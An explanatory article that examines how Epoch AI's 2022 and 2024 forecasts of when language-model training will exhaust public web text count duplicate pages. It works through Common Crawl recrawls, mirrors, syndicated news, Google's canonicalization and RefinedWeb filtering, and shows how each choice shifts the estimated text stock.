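# How data-exhaustion forecasts adjust web text stocks for duplication

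## What do data-exhaustion forecasts compare, and where do duplicates enter?

Data-exhaustion forecasts estimate when the developers of language models will have trained on all the public text that people have written. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of examples. Developers have improved these models partly by training them on more text each year, and training sets have grown much faster than people write new text. If this continues, training sets will eventually be as large as the supply. The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It published its first estimate in November 2022 and a revised one in June 2024. Much of the text on the web is copied, so the estimated supply depends on how a forecaster counts the copies.

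Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) counts one token as about 0.8 English words, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words. Epoch AI's 2022 figures are in words and its 2024 figures are in tokens.

### The crossing point

A data-exhaustion forecast compares the data stock, the total amount of public human-written text that exists at a given date, with the dataset size, the number of tokens in the largest training sets. The exhaustion date is when the dataset size reaches the data stock.

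Forecasters compare these quantities in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because they differ so much. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) put the largest training sets of October 2022 at 2 trillion words. They put the stock of language data of any quality at between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words, which is 1.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude more. For high-quality text alone, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, the gap was less than one order of magnitude.

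The stock of text grows much more slowly than training sets. In the 2022 model, the amount of new text depends on the world's population, the share of people online and the number of words each user writes in a year. The resulting stock grows by about 7% a year, slowing to 1% by 2100, whereas training sets were growing by more than 50% a year at the time. Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of training sets both by extending the historical trend and by estimating how much text developers could use effectively with the computing power they were likely to have. Under the scaling laws they relied on, the best dataset size rises with the square root of computing power, so it grows tenfold when computing power grows a hundredfold.

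Later estimates of dataset growth are higher. In the 2024 revision, dataset sizes grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year (0.38 orders of magnitude). In Epoch AI's running table of training sets, whose latest entries date from August 2025, those for language models grow by a factor of 3.7 a year.

Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the 2024 forecast. Meta trained Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, on some 15 trillion tokens. The 2024 revision compares training sets of this size with a supply of about 300 trillion tokens, which is 20 times as large, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. If training sets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, they will match the supply in 3.4 years, in the autumn of 2027. The published projection, which combines the historical trend with one based on computing power, gives 2028. With growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, halving the supply would bring the date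 forward by less than a year.

In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The 2024 revision gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032, with earlier dates if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text. After text runs out, developers could still make progress by enlarging their models while holding the training set fixed, although Villalobos and colleagues expect the gains to level off.

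### Where the copies come from

Nobody holds a complete copy of the web, so forecasters work from partial ones. The most important is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages maintained by a foundation of the same name. Its crawler, a program that visits and saves web pages, produces a dated snapshot about once a month. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) reports that each snapshot covers 2 to 3 billion addresses and that most open training sets draw on the archive. Common Crawl announced that its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. Forecasters also use the indexed web, the larger set of pages that search engines list. In the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues put Google's index at a median of 250 billion pages, compared with 75 billion unique addresses in Common Crawl.

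Repeat visits are the most obvious source of copies. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that only 0.7 billion of the snapshot's 2.14 billion pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited before. About two thirds of the snapshot therefore comes from return visits. The crawler revisits addresses deliberately, because a page such as a news site's front page is worth saving more than once. Common Crawl has released more than 90 snapshots since 2013. At 2 to 3 billion pages each, 90 snapshots contain 180 to 270 billion captures (a capture is one page as saved on one visit), or roughly two to four for each of the 75 billion unique addresses.

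Pooling more snapshots therefore adds less and less new material. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano model the process as repeated draws from an urn. In the simplest version, each crawl draws a fraction c of the addresses in the urn, and between crawls a fraction α of the urn's addresses survives while new ones replace the rest. The share of one crawl that turns up again t crawls later is c × α^t. This version did not fit Common Crawl's record for 2020 to 2025, which the researchers analysed by domain (roughly, by website). They had to add a permanent core, about 40% of the domains, that every crawl visits. Two snapshots can visit the same site and save different pages from it, so the 40% is not a duplicate share. When they analysed an archive of German academic sites by page address, the permanent core was only about 6%.

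A return visit may also find new text. Common Crawl measures how much its snapshots overlap in content by comparing digests, short codes computed from each page's content, and finds overlaps of the same order as the method's 1% error. This is good evidence that the snapshots share few exact copies, but poor evidence about near-copies, because a changed date or a new advertisement gives a page a different digest even if the article on it is the same. The crawler's schedule also lowers the figure, since the crawler waits longer before returning to a page it found unchanged, as Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, explained in reply to Kim (2023), *Question about the process of crawling*.

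Mirrors, which are the same page under two or more addresses, are another source of duplicates. According to Nagel's reply to Kim, the crawler marks all but one of the addresses as duplicates and visits the marked ones less often, but every capture it has made stays in the archive. A site that moves to a new domain also creates duplicates, because the old captures remain and the crawler saves the pages again under their new addresses.

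Publishers also create near-copies when many outlets buy the same news agency story and edit it. According to *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale (2022)*, a wire service such as the Associated Press distributed a story to American newspapers, its regional bureaus could edit it, and local papers cut it to fit their space. Online aggregators now produce similar near-copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better (2021)* gives an example from a standard news dataset, where two versions of a story differ only in that one opens with "Mineola, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". The paper also describes pages that software generated from a template, identical except for the names of places, businesses or products. A program that looks only for exact matches misses both kinds.

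Whether such copies are a problem depends on how the data is used. *Infini-News (2026)*, a collection of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, keeps them intentionally, which suits researchers who study how stories spread. Its article count therefore includes syndicated copies as well as original articles.

### Ten pages, counted three ways

Deduplication means removing all but one copy of texts judged to be the same, and everything turns on what counts as the same. Suppose an archive holds ten captures from two snapshots:

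- A soup recipe appears three times. The crawler saved it in both snapshots from the same address, and once more from a mirror with identical text.
- A news agency's report on a flood appears four times. One newspaper's version is in both snapshots, unchanged. A second newspaper altered the opening line, and a third cut the last sentence.
- A travel site has two pages of hotel advice, one for Leeds and one for York, that differ only in the name of the city.
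- One essay appears once.

| Text | No deduplication | Lenient deduplication | Strict deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Flood report | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Hotel advice | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Essay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **4** |

Lenient deduplication here removes repeated web addresses and identical texts. Strict deduplication also removes nearly identical texts. Even stricter forms delete repeated passages inside otherwise different pages, or treat two texts with the same meaning as duplicates.

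The duplicate share is the fraction of tokens that deduplication would remove. If the ten captures are equally long, it is 30% under the lenient rule and 60% under the strict one. But if the essay is ten times as long as each of the other pages, the same rules remove only 16% and 32% of the tokens, so the share of duplicate pages is an unreliable guide to the share of duplicate text.

### Three places in the forecast

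Duplicates enter a forecast when the forecaster counts the text in the stock, when she counts the text in training sets, and when she allows for training on the same text more than once.

Duplicates most obviously enter the forecast through the stock. A forecaster who multiplies the number of pages by the average number of words per page counts every copy unless she has already removed the duplicates. A count of unique addresses, such as the 75 billion for Common Crawl, excludes repeat visits to the same address but still includes mirrors and syndicated articles. In the ten-page example, this count would be eight.

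Training sets can contain copies as well. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues defined dataset size as the number of unique datapoints on which a model trains. For language, a datapoint is a word. Since texts repeat words, "unique" most sensibly means that each occurrence of a word in the training text counts once, however many times the model goes through the text. If an article were in the training set under five addresses, its words would then count five times.

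The forecast exhaustion date depends on the ratio between the stock of text and the size of training sets. If half the tokens in both are copies, removing them halves both numbers and leaves the ratio unchanged. The forecast goes wrong when duplicates are counted differently in the two. The date will be too late if only the training sets are deduplicated, and too early if only the stock is.

The last place duplicates enter is the allowance for repeated training. Developers can run several epochs, or full passes over the training set, and a forecaster may raise the stock because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once. If an article appears five times in the training set and the developer runs four epochs, the model trains on the article twenty times. A forecaster who leaves the copies in the stock and then multiplies it to account for several epochs counts the same repetition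 twice.

### Two meanings of "repetition"

Epoch AI's 2024 summary describes its 300 trillion tokens as a "quality and repetition adjusted" stock. Villalobos and colleagues explain that the figure includes only text good enough to train on and accounts for the possibility of training for multiple epochs. Forecasters call this an effective stock. "Repetition" here refers to training on the same text more than once, not to removing duplicate copies from the web data.

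Removing copies makes the stock smaller, while allowing for several epochs makes it larger. Strict deduplication cuts the ten captures above to four texts. If a model reads each of those texts four times, and we assume for simplicity that every reading is worth as much as the first, the effective stock is sixteen, more than the original ten. An effective stock of 300 trillion tokens therefore does not measure how much distinct text exists.

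The same summary attributes the shift in the projected date for high-quality text from 2024 to 2028 to two findings, neither of which concerns how many web pages were copies. The first was that carefully filtered web pages are at least as useful as books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text fivefold. The second was that models can train on the same data for several epochs with little degradation, which raised the effective stock by a further factor of two to five.

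## How did Epoch AI's 2022 estimate treat duplicate text?

The 2022 estimate does not account for training over several epochs, so duplicates can enter its stock only through how it counts text. Villalobos and colleagues built and combined five models of the stock of all language data, regardless of quality. They describe each model briefly in an appendix and refer readers to a public code repository, data-stock, for the full version. Only the Common Crawl model adjusts for repeated text.

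| Model | Median (trillion words) | 90% interval (trillion words) | Discount for copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | 146,000 | 34,100 to 428,000 | None, but counts words as people produce them |
| Internet users | 2,010 | 647 to 6,280 | None, but counts words as people produce them |
| Popular platforms | 441 | 121 to 1,460 | None |
| Indexed websites | 221 | 52 to 6,530 | None |
| Common Crawl | 96 | 45 to 284 | Half of each monthly crawl |
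| All five combined | 741 | 69 to 71,300 | |

### Four models without a discount

The recorded-speech and internet-user models start from the number of people. The speech model assumes that each person speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and that 0.5% to 50% of those words pass through a digital device, such as in a phone call, text message or video meeting. The internet-user model assumes that each person online writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year. As a sanity check, Villalobos and colleagues note that five ten-word messages a day add up to almost 20,000 words a year.

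Neither model needs much of a discount for duplicates, because each counts a word once, when somebody says or types it, and doesn't count it again when a mirror site republishes it. But these models also have the highest medians, and Villalobos and colleagues call the two models that set the top of their range "highly theoretical" and trust them least. Most of what the speech model counts is private conversation that no developer can collect today.

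The popular-platforms model counts all the text and speech that people upload, so a re-uploaded video or a blog post pasted from another blog counts in full. Epoch AI added up a year of YouTube speech (0.13 to 1.3 trillion words), Twitter posts (2 to 20 trillion) and blog posts (0.2 to 2 trillion), then assumed that these make up between 5% and 40% of the internet, which gives 8.9 to 110 trillion words a year. This scaling implicitly assumes that the rest of the internet contains copies at the same rate.

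Twitter accounts for most of the sum, and its upper figure looks too high for reasons unrelated to duplication. The model's assumptions of 500 million tweets a day and 10 to 50 words per tweet give 1.8 to 9.1 trillion words a year, not the stated 2 to 20 trillion. At the top of the range, this discrepancy is about as large as the effect of ignoring a 50% duplicate share.

For indexed websites, the model multiplies tens of billions of sites by 500 to 50,000 words per site and gets 10 to 1,000 trillion words. It deducts nothing for mirrors or syndicated articles. The assumed length varies by a factor of 100, so halving the count to remove copies would change the result far less than the choice of length.

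### The half-new-addresses rule

The Common Crawl model starts from the plain text that Common Crawl extracts from its pages and releases in compressed form. Villalobos and colleagues observed that the crawler was visiting about half the addresses in each monthly crawl for the first time, and assumed that about half the text was therefore new. The appendix gives the inputs, and simple multiplication comes close to the published result:

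| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed text in one monthly crawl | 5 TB | 10 TB |
| Twelve crawls | 60 TB | 120 TB |
| Half of that, for the new addresses | 30 TB | 60 TB |
| Uncompressed, if compressed text takes up 85% (low) or 30% (high) of its original size | 35 TB | 200 TB |
| Words, at 200 million per gigabyte | 7 trillion | 40 trillion |

The published range is 8.3 to 44 trillion new words a year. Without the halving, both the yearly additions and the accumulated stock would double, raising the median stock from 96 trillion words to about 192 trillion. The model's growth rate would stay at 17% a year, because it is the ratio of yearly additions to stock.

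A factor of two in one model changes the combined range little, because the top of that range is a thousand times its bottom. It matters more at the low end. Villalobos and colleagues take about 100 trillion words to be the amount that a single well-funded company such as Google could very likely obtain, and the Common Crawl median is almost exactly the same.

Half was a fair, if slightly high, estimate for crawls of the time. Common Crawl's announcement *June/July 2022 crawl archive now available* (2022), which the paper cites as an example, lists 3.1 billion pages and 1.4 billion new addresses, or 45%. The share was 41% in its *May 2022 crawl archive now available* (2022), 51% in its *August 2022 crawl archive now available* (2022), and 36% in its *November/December 2022 crawl archive now available* (2022).

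The share of new addresses has fallen further since. In Common Crawl's November 2025 crawl, 636 million of the 2.29 billion pages (28%) had new addresses. Counting half of each crawl as new text would now give almost twice as much as the share of new addresses supports.

The share is also lower for the archive as a whole. Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, counted 240 billion page captures from 70 billion unique addresses, so 29% of captures were the first from their address. Using 29% instead of 50% would reduce the median stock from 96 trillion to about 56 trillion words, which is still inside the model's 90% interval.

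### What the rule misses and what it wrongly drops

Common Crawl calls an address new only if no earlier crawl visited it, so adding up the new addresses from every crawl gives a count of unique addresses. The half-new rule is therefore a rough form of lenient deduplication. It uses the address as a proxy for the text, so it can overestimate or underestimate the amount of unique text.

The same text may appear at several addresses, as with mirrors, syndicated news stories, and addresses that differ only in their query string, the part after a question mark. Thompson (2017), in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, asked on Common Crawl's mailing list why the crawl of April 2014 held so many more pages than addresses. Tom Morris, another user of the archive, replied with an analysis of a 1% sample, which held 26.2 million captures from 17.0 million addresses. When he removed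 the query strings, 11.9 million addresses remained, 30% fewer. Some query strings lead to different articles and others reload the same page, so at most 30% of the addresses in the sample were duplicates of this kind. The half-new rule would count all 17.0 million addresses as separate text.

The rule also misses repeated text within otherwise new pages. According to Nagel's slides, Common Crawl's text files keep each page's navigation menus, headers and footers. A site with a thousand new pages therefore contributes its menu a thousand times, and the model counts the words in every copy as new.

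An old address may also hold new text, as a news site's front page does, but the rule discards everything after the first visit. The 2014 crawl gives some idea of how often pages change between visits. It held 2.64 billion captures from 1.72 billion addresses, so 0.92 billion were repeat visits. Common Crawl estimated that the captures included 2.25 billion distinct page contents. If no page had changed between visits, there would have been at most 1.72 billion, one per address. At least 0.53 billion of the repeat visits, or 58%, must therefore have returned a page that differed in some way from the earlier one.

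Much of that difference was probably trivial. Nagel told Thompson that two captures of a page often differ only because the page contains a time stamp, and Morris suspected changing lists of recent articles. Morris also saw a large percentage of error pages in his sample. The crawl was also unusual because 35% of its captures were repeats of an address within the same crawl, compared with 1 to 2% by 2017. The 58% figure shows that repeat captures are often not exact copies, but it is weak evidence that they contained new writing.

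The two errors partly cancel, and the 2022 paper doesn't show which is larger. Finding out would require comparing the texts themselves, including near-copies. In 2017, Nagel thought detecting near-duplicates would be more important than checking for exact ones, and he asked anyone who had tried it to tell Common Crawl.

### Discounts for images and code

Elsewhere in the paper, Villalobos and colleagues adjust directly for copies when they estimate the number of images on the internet. They start from the 3.2 billion pictures that people shared each day on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook in 2015, and extrapolate to between 5 and 20 billion a day in 2022. They then divide by 5 to 15, the number of times they assume people share each image on average, to get between 170 billion and 1 trillion images a year. They cite no source for the 5 to 15, so it is a guess, but the average number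 of copies is the right quantity to estimate. Their text model for popular platforms has no such divisor, although people repost text on social media too. Dividing its median of 441 trillion words by 5 to 15 would leave 29 to 88 trillion. That reduction is probably too large, since photographs may well circulate more than text does, but it gives a sense of how much adjusting for copies could change the estimate.

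The paper also discounts code for a different kind of repetition, because a repository on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, stores earlier versions of its files along with the current ones. It puts the size of these earlier versions at about 100% of the current code for a small, year-old project and up to 600% for a very old one such as the Linux kernel, so current code makes up between a half and a seventh of the total. Villalobos and colleagues assume that it makes up a quarter. They apply this fraction to an estimated 21 to 65 TB of GitHub data, and their final range for code is 0.32 to 4.2 trillion words.

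The quarter comes from MassiveText, the training collection for DeepMind's language model Gopher. Villalobos and colleagues divide the collection's 3.1 TB of GitHub data by 844 GB, which they treat as the size of the source code alone. They do not explain the 844 GB. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, give the GitHub portion as 3.1 TB and 422 billion tokens. Stored at two bytes each, which is enough for Gopher's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, those tokens take up exactly 844 GB. If that is where the number comes from, the ratio compares code with a more compact encoding of the same code and does not measure the space taken up by old versions. A quarter would still fall within the range of overheads that Villalobos and colleagues report for actual repositories, so the discount may be about right despite the flawed argument for it.

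Removing old versions also leaves other copies in place, so if a thousand projects include the same library, the estimate counts it a thousand times.

### The high-quality stock

For high-quality text, Villalobos and colleagues used a different method. They estimated the three components that they could count and scaled the sum up:

- Books come to between 0.62 and 1.8 trillion words. The paper averages an estimate based on yearly publishing with one based on 10 to 30 million e-books of 100,000 words each. The second draws on 12 million titles in Amazon's Kindle store and 20 million books in the Internet Archive, a digital library. The range leaves room for titles that appear in both, though the paper does not discuss the overlap.
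- Scientific papers come to between 0.6 and 1 trillion words, from up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words.
- Code comes to between 0.32 and 4.2 trillion words, after the discount for old versions.

To estimate a total, Villalobos and colleagues looked at the contents of The Pile, MassiveText and the training data for Google's PaLM model. About half of each was text from the web, such as filtered pages and social media conversations, and most of the rest was books, papers, code and news. They assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30% to 50% of a hypothetical high-quality dataset, and arrived at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. At the midpoint of 40%, those three sources supply 3.6 trillion words. The other 5.4 trillion, mostly web text, are inferred from the assumed proportion.

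Nobody counted those 5.4 trillion words, so the method had no step for removing copies. It would still give 9 trillion if every high-quality web page had ten mirrors, or none. Copied pages therefore can't inflate the estimate, but the estimate also contains no information about how much distinct, high-quality web text exists.

The proportions depend on whether one measures each part of MassiveText by its size or by how often Gopher's training drew on it. Rae and colleagues list both. Web pages were 25% of the collection by size but 58% of the text that the model sampled, because the researchers had tuned the mixture for the best performance. Books and code together were 49% by size and 30% by sampling, almost exactly the two ends of the range that the 2022 estimate assumes. If 3.6 trillion words are 49% of the total, the total is about 7.3 trillion; if they are 30%, it is 12 trillion. Rae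 and colleagues had also removed similar documents from MassiveText, so its proportions describe a collection after deduplication. The 2022 estimate uses those proportions but doesn't include a measurement of how much text the deduplication removed.

### Unique datapoints against a mixed stock

Villalobos and colleagues measure every training set in unique datapoints, but they don't apply one definition of uniqueness to their estimates of the stock. The speech and internet-user models count words once, as people produce them. The Common Crawl model approximates a count by unique address, while the platform and indexed-website models count whatever is online. The high-quality estimate infers its web portion from a ratio.

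The combined stock therefore averages estimates that treat duplicates differently, so no single correction would turn it into a count of distinct text. The copies left in the stock push the forecast date too late where developers had already deduplicated their training sets, as with MassiveText. The paper's list of limitations covers synthetic data, economic shifts that could change how much data people produce, and better ways of extracting good text from poor sources, but not duplicate text.

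## Did Epoch AI's 2024 estimate remove duplicates?

The 2024 calculation has no step that removes duplicate text. Its page count comes from Google, which groups copies of a page when it builds its search index, so the estimate probably leaves out many exact duplicates. It is less clear how the estimate treats near-copies and repeated passages, and the paper's wording supports three readings.

### From web pages to tokens

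For the revision, Villalobos and colleagues replaced the average of five models with one main estimate of the text on the indexed web:

S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − y₀)

Here S(y) is the stock in year y, N is the number of "unique web pages" in the indexed web, B is the average number of bytes of plain text on a page, and T is the number of tokens per byte. The last term grows the stock at a yearly rate g from the starting year y₀, and Villalobos and colleagues settled on a g between 0% and 10%. They then multiplied the stock by a quality factor (the share of web text good enough to train on) and by an allowance for training over several epochs.

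| Step | Central value | 95% interval or assumed range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Stock in 2024 | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens |
| Quality factor | | 10% to 40% |
| Allowance for several epochs | | 3 to 5 times |
| Effective stock | about 400 trillion tokens | |

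At 4 bytes per token, a page of 7,000 bytes holds 1,750 tokens, and 250 billion such pages hold 438 trillion. The published median of 510 trillion comes from a simulation that draws each input from a range of values. It is probably higher because the middle values of those ranges give a larger stock. For example, the midpoint between 2 and 5 bytes per token on a logarithmic scale is 3.2, which gives more tokens per page than 4 does.

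The number of pages is by far the most uncertain of the three inputs. If the inputs vary independently, it accounts for almost 90% of the variance in the logarithm of the stock. Removing half the text as duplicates would halve the median, but the new median would still be well inside the published interval.

The midpoints of the last two ranges, again on a logarithmic scale, are 20% and 3.9. Multiplying 510 trillion by both gives 395 trillion, which matches the paper's effective stock. The allowance for epochs comes from a law for training on repeated data that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted in 2023. That law puts the largest gain at 3 to 15 times, but Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper limit to 5 because larger gains would take many more epochs than developers normally run. Epoch AI's summary gives a range of 2 to 5 times, and the same arithmetic with that range gives about 320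 trillion, close to the summary's 300 trillion.

The paper's separate estimate for Common Crawl is based on the archive's 75 billion unique web addresses. At 1,750 tokens each, these hold 131 trillion tokens, and the published figure is 130 trillion. This count excludes repeat visits to the same address but no other duplicates.

Even this light deduplication makes a large difference. The paper also describes Common Crawl as a collection of over 250 billion web pages, which is roughly its number of captures. Using that number would have given 438 trillion tokens and made the archive look as large as Google's index.

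For the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach, Villalobos and colleagues used statistics from the major online platforms to estimate that users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled this to the number of internet users in other years and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens. They did not subtract text that users repost, but this does not affect the projected date because they use the total only as an upper bound.

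### Counting Google's pages with 100 words

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from the number of results it reports for ordinary words, using a method from *Estimating search engine index size variability* (van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2016). The method divides the number of results reported for a word by the share of pages in a fixed collection that contain it. The website *Daily estimated size of the World Wide Web*, which applies the method, gives an example in which Google reports 14.1 billion pages containing "the" and the index is estimated at about 23.6 billion pages. This implies that about 60% of pages contain the word.

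Villalobos and colleagues used RefinedWeb as their fixed collection. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) built it by filtering and deduplicating the English pages in Common Crawl, as they describe in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 "pivot words" evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of frequency, so that the list ran from common words to rare ones. Each word gave a separate estimate of the index's size, with a median of 250 billion pages and a mean of 330 billion.

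Duplicates can distort this method's estimates. Suppose a word appears mostly in template pages, and deduplication has removed most of those pages from RefinedWeb. If Google still counts them, the word will be more common in Google's index than in RefinedWeb, and the estimate from that word will be too high. Words that are rare in template pages will give estimates that are too low. Averaging over 100 words reduces the problem, but only if the words are a representative mix.

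The estimate also depends on where Google's totals come from. Villalobos and colleagues collected them through the Custom Search API, an interface that lets programs run searches. Van den Bosch and colleagues had used the totals on Google's ordinary results page, which are about half as large for the same words. Those totals would give an index of about 125 billion pages and a stock of about 255 trillion tokens, as large a reduction as a 50% duplicate share would cause. Villalobos and colleagues do not explain why the two sets of totals differ.

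The estimate also depends on how much of the web is in English. Villalobos and colleagues use a share of 45%, taken from Common Crawl, and note that a share of 20%, which one observatory of online languages reports, would make their estimate of the web 2.25 times as large.

The result is also unstable over time. *A longitudinal analysis of search engine index size* reports that estimates for Google and Bing varied dramatically between March 2006 and January 2015, and concludes that this casts doubt on one-off estimates. The figure of 250 billion is a one-off estimate. Villalobos and colleagues found no upward trend in the size of Google's index over the past decade, although the number of internet users has kept growing. One explanation they suggest is that Google keeps the index within a fixed range and drops the least useful pages as better ones appear. If so, the web could grow without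 the estimate changing.

Broken links are another possible explanation. Between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, according to the studies that Villalobos and colleagues cite, and some of the lost pages reappear at new addresses. A current search index would normally drop the old address, but Common Crawl's count of unique addresses goes back to 2013 and includes both the old and new ones.

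### What Google does with copies

Google calls choosing between copies of a page canonicalization, and notes that people often call it deduplication. According to Google's *What is canonicalization*, the indexing system identifies the main content of each page, groups pages where that content is the same or very similar, and chooses one page to represent the group. Most of the document's examples are technical duplicates, such as the mobile and desktop versions of a page, or a list of products sorted in different ways. A translated page counts as a duplicate only if the main text is still in the original language.

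Google's statements leave some doubt about whether its index keeps the other pages in a cluster. Search Engine Journal quotes Gary Illyes of Google as saying that Google determines "which version should be kept in the index". But in its guide to how search works, Google describes the other pages as alternate versions that it may still show, for instance to someone searching on a phone, and says the index may store information about the whole cluster.

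Some near-copies stay in Google's index. According to a Google guide quoted in Practical Ecommerce's *How Google Detects Duplicate Content*, a search may match thousands or even millions of pages, some very similar, and Google then shows only the most relevant ones. Google could not hide the near-copies at search time if it had already removed them all.

The Custom Search API also has a filter for duplicate results, which Google applies by default. Google's reference page for search requests, *Method*, lists the filter, and its *XML API reference* describes the same default for a related interface. But the filter may not affect the reported total. The API never returns more than 100 results for a search, so a total in the billions cannot be a count of results that passed the filter.

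In the earlier example, the number of pages in Google's index would depend on what Google counts as "very similar". The ten captures come from eight unique addresses. Google would merge the soup recipe with its mirror, leaving seven pages. If it also merged the three versions of the flood report and the two pages of hotel advice, four would remain. Google's documentation does not give the similarity threshold, so its index could match either the lenient or the strict count.

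Counting only distinct pages would still count some text more than once, because pages on the same site share menus, headers and footers. The 2024 paper's appendix on tokenization gives a hint of how much this matters. Villalobos and colleagues measured 1,000 random pages from RefinedWeb and found an average of 621 to 653 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, whereas the stock calculation assumes 1,750 tokens per page. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of pages RefinedWeb keeps, but part must come from how Penedo and colleagues prepared the text. They extracted only the main content of each page, because they found menus and advertisements in Common Crawl's ready-made text files, and they later deleted long passages that appeared elsewhere in the data.

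Google's index also differs from Common Crawl in a way that has the opposite effect, because Google leaves out some of the pages it processes and lists low quality among the reasons. The 250 billion pages have therefore already been filtered for quality once. Villalobos and colleagues then apply a quality factor they based on Common Crawl, so they may discount for some low-quality text twice.

### What the quality factor measures

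Villalobos and colleagues write that they are 95% certain that developers can use between 10% and 40% of "deduplicated web data" without significantly compromising performance. They cite RefinedWeb and an experiment on discarding training data as evidence, but their descriptions of both differ from what the original papers report.

Penedo and colleagues began with every page in Common Crawl, blocked adult and fraudulent sites, extracted the main text and kept the pages in English, which left about 48% of the pages. Their filters then removed 50.8% of the extracted text by cutting spam, pages with excessive repetition and leftover lines such as navigation buttons. Deduplication removed half of the rest, leaving 24.6% of the extracted English text. Villalobos and colleagues put the reduction from filtering at around 30%.

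Filtering alone keeps 49% of the text, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range, while filtering and deduplication together keep 25%, which is close to the middle of it.

The half that deduplication removed also likely understates how much duplication there was by Penedo and colleagues' own criteria. They removed similar documents, as well as any passage of more than 50 tokens that appeared elsewhere. But comparing the whole archive at once was impractical, so they split it into 100 parts and deduplicated each part separately. To catch repeat visits, they also removed any page whose address they had already kept in an earlier part. Two near-copies under different addresses could still survive if they were in different parts.

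RefinedWeb's total size provides another check on the quality factor, which has to cover everything removed between Common Crawl's plain text and a usable dataset. At 1,750 tokens each, the 70 billion unique addresses in Nagel's 2023 count hold about 123 trillion tokens. About 55 trillion of these are in English, assuming 45% of the pages are English and of average length. Penedo and colleagues obtained 5 trillion tokens, or 9% of the English total, which is just below Epoch AI's range. Their rules were strict, and another developer might keep more, but the result suggests that 20% is high if the factor has to cover the removal of menus, poor text and duplicates.

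The second piece of evidence comes from *When Less is More* (2023), in which Marion, Wang and colleagues tested whether discarding some training data improves a model. They scored each passage by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, and trained new models on the passages with low, middling or high scores. Training on the middle half of passages by score worked best, with a test perplexity 0.97% lower than training on all the data. Training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%.

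In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues convert this result to a share of the web. They write that regular filtering first reduced the Common Crawl data to 20% of its original size, and that the best model used half of the remainder, or 10% of the original. This matches the bottom of their range for the quality factor. But the 20% in Marion and colleagues' paper is the size of a random sample, so it doesn't measure how much of the text was good. They used a sample because each variant of the experiment required training a new model, and using the full data would have been too expensive.

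The 20% is puzzling even as a sample size. If the sample's 7.6 billion tokens were 20% of the "full snapshot", the snapshot would have held 38 billion. A Common Crawl snapshot of 3 billion pages holds about 5 trillion tokens, at 1,750 per page. Marion and colleagues had already filtered their data, so they may have meant 20% of a much smaller, filtered set. They do not report how much the filters removed, which is the figure needed to calculate the quality factor.

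Villalobos and colleagues assume that the data was deduplicated, but this is also uncertain. Marion and colleagues excluded "repetitive documents" and compared their filters to the deduplication steps in other projects. But a repetitive document may be one that repeats itself, and their description of the data does not mention a search for copies across documents.

The experiment also varies repetition along with quality. Marion and colleagues trained all their smaller models on 33 billion tokens regardless of dataset size, which meant 4.4 epochs over the full data, almost 9 over the best half and almost 15 over the best 30%. Villalobos and colleagues conclude from the results that using the remaining text has no benefit over repeating the best 10%. If the quality factor already assumes that developers repeat the best text, multiplying it by an allowance for several epochs counts some of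 that repetition twice.

Marion and colleagues' larger models, with 1.5 billion parameters, went through the full data only once. Choosing the middle half still lowered perplexity by 1.5%. But randomly chosen subsets also did well at this size, in some cases better than the full data, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the poor quality of the discarded text.

### Three readings of the calculation

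The 510 trillion tokens may already exclude duplicates. The formula uses the number of "unique web pages" and the quality factor applies to "deduplicated web data", which is consistent if the stock is deduplicated. Epoch AI has since described the stock this way. Its August 2024 report on whether AI training could keep growing through 2030 estimated that the indexed web contains around 500 trillion tokens "after deduplication". The report's summary gives the figure as 500 trillion words of unique text, which would be 625 trillion tokens, but its calculations use 500 trillion tokens, so "words" appears to be a mistake.

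The report refers to the earlier paper and describes no new deduplication. If the 510 trillion had still contained many copies, removing them would have produced a much smaller number. The phrase "after deduplication" therefore shows how Epoch AI understood its estimate, but it is not independent evidence that the estimate was free of copies. The word "unique" is also weak evidence, because Villalobos and colleagues also use it for Common Crawl's 75 billion addresses, many of which hold copied text.

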